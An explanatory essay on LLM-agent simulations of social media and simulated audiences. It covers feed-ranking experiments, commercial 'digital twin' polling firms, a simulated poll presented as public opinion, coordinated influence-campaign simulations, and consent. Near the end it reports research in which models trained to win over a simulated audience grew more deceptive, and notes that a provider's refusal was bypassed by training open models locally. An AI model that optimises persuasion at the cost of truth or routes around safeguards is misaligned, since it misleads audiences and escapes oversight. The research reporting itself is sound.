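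Later evidence shows why switching an algorithm off may be a poor test of the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could separately test the effects of switching it on and switching it off.

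People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the Ukraine war and the investigations into Donald Trump. The overall shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Those who switched to the chronological feed didn't shift significantly. Affective polarization didn't change in either group.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those assigned to the algorithm followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who kept the chronological feed. These follows remain when someone turns the algorithm off, so a chronological feed keeps showing posts from accounts the algorithm helped the user find. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the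 researchers couldn't measure.

People can also react to individual posts without changing their general attitudes. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how each post made them feel about both political groups. Compared with posts from a chronological feed, posts from the engagement-based feed made people feel better about their own side and worse about the other. It is unclear whether these reactions add up to a lasting change in attitudes.

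### A popularity ranking tested in simulation and on people

In most field experiments, one participant's clicks have almost no effect on what the others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with human participants on a small, artificial news site, where each person's choices changed the list that the next person saw.

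The study began with 432 people choosing from lists of ten news articles in random order. Each list covered a single event, with articles from outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right. People preferred articles that matched their own politics, and moving an article up one place made it about 9 percent more likely to be clicked. People with extreme views said they would like or share about half of what they clicked, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

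The researchers gave these habits to rule-based simulated users and ranked the articles by popularity points:

points within the user's own camp = 1 + η if the user likes or shares the article, otherwise 1

points within the other camps = (1 − λ) × points within the user's own camp

Here η is the reward for engagement and λ is the degree of personalization. With η at 100, a click from someone who likes or shares half of what they click is worth 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51 points on average, and a click from someone who does so 35 percent of the time is worth 36. People with extreme views like or share more of what they click, so they have more influence on what everyone in their camp sees. With λ at 1, clicks from the other camps don't count, so nothing offsets that influence.

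The simulation predicted that combining high values of η and λ would lead people to choose more extreme articles and would push the two sides' choices further apart. The researchers then tested this prediction on 1,534 new participants. Clicks on extreme articles from people's own side rose by about 20 percent, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. Across four topics and two versions of the ranking, the predicted and observed outcomes correlated at 0.88.

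That is an impressive result for such a simple model, partly because the habits came from one group of people and the prediction was tested on another. However, a correlation across eight cases is a rough measure, and it can be high even if every prediction is too large. The human experiment also changed both settings together, so only the simulation can separate their effects. The experiment measured clicks, and people's opinions may not have changed.

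The experiment also provides a benchmark for the effect of position. If each place higher in the feed brings 9 percent more clicks, the first three of ten otherwise equal articles would get 39 percent of clicks, compared with 30 percent if position didn't matter. If the same rate continued down a list of 40, the first three would get 24 percent. In the earlier simulation, GPT-4o-mini agents gave 70 percent of their engagement to the first three of 40 posts. People scrolling a real feed may give up sooner than people choosing from a short list, but a difference this large suggests that the agents paid too much attention to the beginning of the prompt.

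### Bridging, chronological order and exposure to opponents

| Policy | Simulations | Experiments on real feeds | How comparable the outcomes are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Cross-party comments rose from 15 to 66.5 percent in 2023 (GPT-3.5); cross-party ties rose from 8 to 13 percent in 2025 (GPT-4o-mini) | Small fall in affective polarization across five rankings; no significant effect from upranking bridging posts alone (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) | Poorly: replies and ties compared with feelings |
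| Chronological order | More equal attention; segregation persisted | No effect on affective polarization; no significant change in the accounts people followed after the algorithm was off (Gauthier and colleagues) | Partly: both include who follows whom |
| Exposure to opponents | Almost no change in ties; opinions moved closer together in one simulation and often further apart in another | No measurable effect on attitudes from reducing like-minded posts (Nyhan and colleagues) | Partly: both include opinions, but the feeds differed |

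Bridging had effects in the hoped-for direction in both simulations and field experiments, but on different outcomes. The ranking rules match more closely than the outcomes. Uprank Bridging works much like the rule in Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 simulation, since both use a classifier to find constructive writing, and both had small effects. The 2023 simulation's rule, which produced the most dramatic simulated result, has no close counterpart in the field and so remains untested on people. It ranked posts by actual likes from the other party, whereas Diverse Approval uses a language model's guess about what both parties would value. The researchers didn't systematically check those guesses against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans.

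Demoting hostile posts is a policy with some of the best field evidence, but neither of Törnberg's two experiments included it, although it would be easy to add to either platform. If agents' ratings of the other party didn't improve when hostile posts disappeared from their feeds, the simulation would be missing an effect that researchers have measured in people.

Simulation researchers would have to collect those ratings before and after the run, and give the agents a memory so that the ratings could change. Field researchers could help by recording the accounts participants follow, as Gauthier and colleagues did.

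The simulation and the field experiment agree most clearly on chronological feeds. The simulated network stayed segregated, and real X users who switched off the algorithm kept following much the same kinds of accounts. The reasons may differ, because the algorithm had already influenced the X users' networks, whereas the simulated agents had a chronological feed from the start. A simulation could copy the field experiment by running an engagement-ranked feed until a network has formed and then switching half of the agents to a chronological one.

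The usual simulation measures would also have missed the main result on X. Opinion variance doesn't change if everyone moves the same distance to the right. The E–I index doesn't change if Republicans and Democrats each follow more conservative accounts but the overall share of cross-party ties stays the same. Simulation studies should also report the average opinion and the politics of the most-followed accounts.

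The evidence on exposure to opponents is the hardest to compare. When Facebook showed people fewer like-minded posts, most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, whereas simulated feeds replaced allies' posts with opponents' posts. Field experiments that increased exposure to the other side more directly have had mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues cite one that reduced polarization and another that increased it. The simulation results are just as mixed, so almost any field result would agree with one of them.

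### What happens when everyone's feed changes

In all the experiments on real platforms, most users kept their old feeds. The 2020 experiment on like-minded sources was very large for a social science study, but its participants were only about one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users.

If a platform changed everyone's feed, politicians and journalists would soon notice which of their posts lost readers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* argues that this would strengthen the effect, because creators would write more constructively and less polarized users would share less divisive material. That may be right, but creators could also learn to raise a divisive post's classifier score, for example by beginning an attack on the other party with a personal story and a few compassionate phrases.

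The new feed could also gradually change who follows whom. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, seven weeks were enough to change which accounts people followed, and this affected what they saw even in a chronological feed. Over several years, this might matter more than the immediate effect of seeing different posts. An experiment that gives the new feed to scattered individuals can measure changes in their own follows, but not the changes their friends would make if they had the new feed too.

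The strongest remaining argument for simulation is that it could let researchers study these platform-wide changes. But most of the simulated platforms described earlier leave out creators' incentives. Their agents gain nothing from a larger audience, so their writing can't adapt to a new ranking, though their follower networks can.

A more useful simulation would include some agents that are instructed to attract readers and told how many each of their posts reached. Researchers could run it first with one agent in 10,000 on the new feed, or as small a share as the population allows, and then with every agent on it. The difference between the two runs would estimate the effects that a field experiment misses. That estimate would be credible only if the first run matched the results for real people.

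Some field experiments could also come closer to testing a platform-wide change. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside researchers can build and run parts of open platforms such as Bluesky, including recommendation systems, on live networks. Mastodon is made up of many separate servers, so researchers might persuade some whole communities to change their feeds while others keep the old ones. Creators would then have more reason to adapt than if only scattered users' feeds changed, although users on different servers can still follow one another.

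### Predictions before a field trial

Most comparisons between simulations and people use results that researchers already know, so a match may occur because researchers adjusted the personas to fit or because the model's training data included the results. Publishing the simulation's predictions before anyone has seen the field data would prevent both problems.

D'Ignazi and colleagues came fairly close to this. They ran their simulations before the human experiment and used them to decide how many people they needed. But the same team ran both parts, the simulated users followed rules instead of using a language model, and the test took place on an artificial news site.

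In a full test, the field researchers would announce the rankings, the population and the exact outcome measures in advance. Simulation teams would then fix their models, personas and code, and publish a predicted effect for every ranking, with an uncertainty range. Someone from neither group would score the predictions when the results came in.

The simulation should also predict results more accurately than simpler methods. One is to predict no effect for every ranking, which would do quite well for affective polarization. Another is to describe the experiment to the same language model and ask what will happen. If that forecast is as accurate as the simulation, simulating the agents' posts and interactions did not improve the prediction.

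The choice of outcome matters just as much. Affective polarization would be a poor basis for comparing the five rankings in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, because the differences between their effects were too small to distinguish from chance. A simulation that put them in the right order could have done so by chance. The number of likes, shares and other actions on X varied much more between rankings. The next table shows the measured changes, as percentages of an average of about two actions a day, beside invented predictions.

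| Ranking | Measured change | Invented prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | +14% | +10% | 4 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | +24% | +10% | 14 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | +39% | +20% | 19 |
| Diverse Approval | −24% | −10% | 14 |
| Add News | −2% | +10% | 12 |

The average error of these predictions is 12.6 percentage points, which is 39 percent lower than the 20.6 points from predicting no change for every ranking. The simulation would also have correctly identified Diverse Approval as the ranking most likely to reduce activity, which a platform would want to know before a trial.

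Researchers may be able to test a simulation's predictions without waiting for a new field experiment. Stray's team has said that a companion study will report further results, including how toxic participants' own posts were under each ranking. Törnberg and colleagues measured the toxicity of posts in their 2023 simulation, so a similar platform could produce predictions for the same outcome. The test would be fair if researchers published the predictions before the companion study appeared and used a model whose training data ended before then.

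Passing such a test would mainly support using the simulation to predict what happens when a few people get a new feed. Before using it to predict the effects of a platform-wide change, researchers would need to test its predictions in at least a few communities where everyone's feed changed.

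## Uses in business, government and manipulation

Companies already sell simulated audiences, mostly as a cheaper and faster substitute for surveys and focus groups. Artificial Societies, a British company, sells the product closest to the simulated platforms described earlier. Its agents discuss a product or marketing campaign and influence one another's reactions, according to Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese overview of the industry.

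### Simile and Aaru

Joon Sung Park, who led the work on the 2023 town and the interview agents, founded Simile with colleagues and runs it. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. Its clients include Deloitte and CVS Health, which used 400,000 "agentic twins" to explore how to get patients to take their medicine. CVS's venture arm also invests in Simile, so CVS isn't a disinterested reference. Simile says clients use its agents to rehearse earnings calls, model the outcomes of lawsuits and test policy changes.

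The company's head of product says its accuracy ranges from 85 to 99 percent, depending on the scenario and the population. Those figures could measure how often it matches individual answers, how closely it matches a population's average or, like the 85 percent in Park's 2024 study, how accurately it predicts people's answers relative to how consistently they repeat them.

Simile charges partly by the number of agents, but a larger panel doesn't remove errors that the agents share. If the model overstates support for a product by 5 percentage points, paying for 400,000 agents instead of 1,000 will hardly improve the estimate.

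The polling company Gallup has interviewed about 1,000 members of its panel to test Simile's method. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report that simulated answers came close enough to people's to justify more work, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. They describe the validation as independent, although Gallup is Simile's partner and Simile advertises a joint waiting list. Gallup won't base published population estimates on simulated responses, and it still considers direct surveys the best method for official statistics.

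Aaru, founded in 2024, relies less on interviews. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company builds agents from data such as card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records. Its clients and investors include EY, Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer. A funding round in December 2025 valued it at up to $1 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was under $10 million.

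*An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) describes how Aaru used census and other demographic data to create thousands of simulated voters and gave them news that such people might read. Aaru predicted a narrow win for Kamala Harris in the presidential election. Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) reported that most of Aaru's predictions were wrong. Cofounder Cameron Fink replied that "53-47 is not significantly different from 48-52" and that AI polling was still more accurate than traditional polling. His first point is fair, since conventional forecasters also gave Harris slightly better odds, but one close election can't show whether Aaru's method is better or worse than traditional polling.

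Aaru now cites New York's mayoral primary, in which its simulation reportedly came within 2,000 votes of the final count. This would be strong evidence if Aaru had published the forecast in advance along with its forecasts for other races, because a company that simulates many elections can otherwise advertise only its closest result.

Its other main example is an EY survey of 3,600 people, in which 82 percent said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Cofounder Ned Koh puts the real figure at 20 to 30 percent. Aaru's simulation produced a figure of about 40 percent, which is closer to Koh's than the survey result was. People often predict their own behaviour badly, but this is a single question, and the model's training data may have included statistics on the subject. Huxiu cites the same exercise as a success because Aaru's results closely matched EY's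 survey. The test is almost impossible to fail if both agreement and disagreement with the survey count as success.

A study of another vendor, Electric Twin, found that its simulated respondents' answers mostly fell within the range of real people's answers, according to CMOtech Asia. The study also found that human panels recruited from different sources could lead a company to different conclusions, so falling within their range may be a lenient standard.

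### A forecast of 14 Senate races

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a better test, because the researchers finalized their forecasts five weeks before the vote. They created 1,000 personas for each of 14 states and used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate how each persona would vote. They compared the forecasts with preliminary returns.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
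|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, so the average lean can be removed from it. This leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls. About half of the polls' advantage therefore came from their smaller average lean, and with only 14 races, the rest could easily be chance. Verasight, which sells surveys, tested its own simulation, not Simile's or Aaru's.

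The simulated voters reproduced the direction of most differences between demographic groups but understated their size. The models in the July 2026 benchmark described earlier exaggerated such differences, so a customer can't assume that simulations always err in the same direction. Adding data doesn't reliably make the estimates more accurate. When Morris and colleagues added voter files, attitudes and a better model in an earlier test, the estimate of midterm voting intentions improved but the estimate of Donald Trump's approval got worse.

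### Simulated opinion in public policy

Official statisticians could use simulated respondents to test survey questions, without treating their answers as data. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, propose testing alternative wordings of a question about eating fruit on simulated respondents before asking real people. The slides also warn that people with identical demographic profiles eat very differently and that the models can't tell them apart. The slides aren't evidence that an agency has adopted the method, but it is sensible because the real survey would still follow.

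A riskier use is to present simulated answers as public opinion. In March 2026, the think tank Heartland Forward published *Maternal Health Poll*, which Aaru had conducted entirely on simulated people. The poll reported that 78.8 percent of "Americans" supported more federal funding to reduce maternal deaths. It described Aaru's method at the end and claimed that, unlike traditional polling, the method was not subject to bias.

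It also reported that nearly 60 percent of respondents, or someone close to them, had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated respondents have no such experiences to report, so a model can only estimate how common the complications are. A health department that used the figure to plan services would be mistaking an estimate for reports from patients.

Tangermann recounts in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* that Axios reported the results as the views of American adults and later had to add that Aaru is an AI simulation company. The poll aggregator 50+1 cited the episode when explaining why it excludes simulated polls. Most Americans may well support the funding, but this poll is weak evidence that they do, and legislators deciding how to vote could easily have mistaken it for a survey of real people.

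A platform can make a similar mistake if overly partisan personas make a bridging feed look useless. It may drop the idea and never run the field trial that would have revealed the error. The platform is more likely to correct an overly optimistic result, because the feed eventually reaches real users. A regulator that required a ranking policy based on a simulation could impose the same error on every platform at once, which is one reason policy advice faces the strictest requirements in robustness audits.

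### Simulated influence campaigns

Researchers have also simulated people who try to manipulate a platform. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), ten of 50 agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 agents were ordinary users with personas based on real Twitter accounts, and half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign. The campaigners either knew only their goal, knew both their goal and their allies, or held regular group discussions about strategy.

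| | Goal only | Known allies | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' reshares that went to one another's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Reshares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The campaign agents coordinated about as closely when they knew who their allies were as when they discussed strategy, which suggests that a campaign could need less human direction. The evidence that coordination persuaded anyone is much weaker. Ordinary agents reshared more campaign posts, but the campaign's audience did not become more diverse, and Orlando and colleagues note that using the hashtag doesn't imply agreement. Each version also had only three runs.

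Coordination also made the campaigners easier to spot. The similarity between the sets of posts they reshared rose from 0.28 to 0.35, compared with 0.11 among ordinary agents. Platforms could use such simulations to test tools for detecting coordinated accounts, although a tool that detects these agents might miss a campaign designed to avoid detection.

A coordinated campaign may succeed simply because more people see its messages. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) separated the effect of exposure from that of the number of accounts. They used seven small and medium-sized open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. In each trial, 12 ordinary agents discussed a platform policy, such as labels for AI content, for six rounds. From the second round on, each agent saw one planted post and four ordinary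 ones. The planted posts came from either one account or four accounts making the same argument.

Four accounts were not reliably more persuasive than one. On a stance scale from −3 to +3, their extra effect was +0.057 in the four main models and −0.040 in three larger ones, and neither was statistically significant. A campaign with many accounts can still be dangerous if those accounts reach more people.

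In the same experiment, agents' wording became more alike when they saw a feed of other agents' posts ranked by likes. Similarity rose by only about 0.01 on a scale with a maximum of 1, though it rose in both groups of models. Ranking may not be the cause, because agents in the comparison group saw no posts, and reading the same posts in random order might have had the same effect. Agents can also use similar wording while expressing different opinions.

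Usman and Williamson had trouble measuring belief in an earlier, exploratory stage. They used two language models to classify whether agents supported a false claim, but the models' labels matched in only 43.6 percent of cases and led to different conclusions about whether the interventions helped. Anyone who relied on such labels to choose a propaganda message, or a platform's defence against one, could choose wrongly.

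### Training models to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to please a simulated audience makes it more deceptive. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winning ones. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

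The next table gives results for a version of the training that also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. A win rate of 50 percent means no improvement over the untrained model. GPT-4o judged whether messages misrepresented the facts.

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
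| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase on social media, from 17 deceptive posts out of 1,024 to about 49. The increase is large and consistent but starts from a low level, and Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

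Some of the summary's other figures combine results from different conditions. The 6.3 percent gain in sales and the 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing come from Llama trained in two different ways, and the election figures combine a gain for Llama with harms for Qwen. When the researchers replaced the audience's biographies with demographic profiles, misleading sales claims and populist language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

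El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent), almost exactly the simulated rate. This is good evidence that what a model learns from a simulated audience can work on people. It does not show that people were rewarding deception, because this case had some of the weakest evidence of deception. The judge evaluated the pitches three times, and in two of those runs the rate of deceptive pitches was the same before and after training.

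### What a simulated audience adds for manipulators

Inaccurate simulations limit propagandists too. Verasight's simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024, many of whom a campaign would especially want to persuade. Manipulators can also show two messages to real users and count the responses, which is often cheap and doesn't depend on an accurate simulation.

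Simulation lets manipulators screen thousands of drafts without alerting a platform's moderators, then try the best few on people. Mistakes are also less serious for them than for a platform, because they can abandon a message that fails, while a platform that chooses a bad feed may expose all its users to it. Legitimate campaigns have similar reasons to be interested. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes the appeal of focus groups made up of hundreds or thousands of simulated voters.

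On this evidence, simulated audiences probably give manipulators a modest advantage in choosing messages. Safeguards at AI companies can only partly reduce this advantage. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election content, but they could train the open models on their own hardware. Restrictions on coordinated accounts and undisclosed advertising apply no matter how a campaign chose its messages, so they may be more useful than trying to control the simulations.

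### Consent and privacy

Agents that imitate particular people raise a consent problem that ordinary surveys don't, because customers can keep asking them new questions. Someone who agrees to a two-hour interview about work and family may not want an agent to answer for them about abortion, debt or illness. Meaningful consent would need to cover which topics the agent can be asked about, which customers can use it and for how long, and give people a way to have their agent deleted.

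Purchase data make consent harder still, since a person who orders dinner is unlikely to expect the order to help build a simulated voter. Koh told Fortune that clients most often ask Aaru about users of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. He said many of these users hide this even from their families. He gives their secrecy as a reason to simulate them, but it also calls for caution.

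An agent that represents a broad group may reveal little about any one person. The risk to an individual grows when the agent's age, postcode, income and purchases match theirs, even if the company has removed the name. The agent's answers could then expose something that person chose to keep private, or lead an employer or insurer to believe they hold an opinion or have an illness that they don't. Better models would make such errors less likely but would increase the risk of exposing private information.

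Agents' predictions also become less accurate as the world changes. Gallup plans to measure how quickly this happens, and companies could use such results to set an expiry date for each agent. That would protect customers from outdated answers and keep people from being represented indefinitely by opinions they no longer hold.
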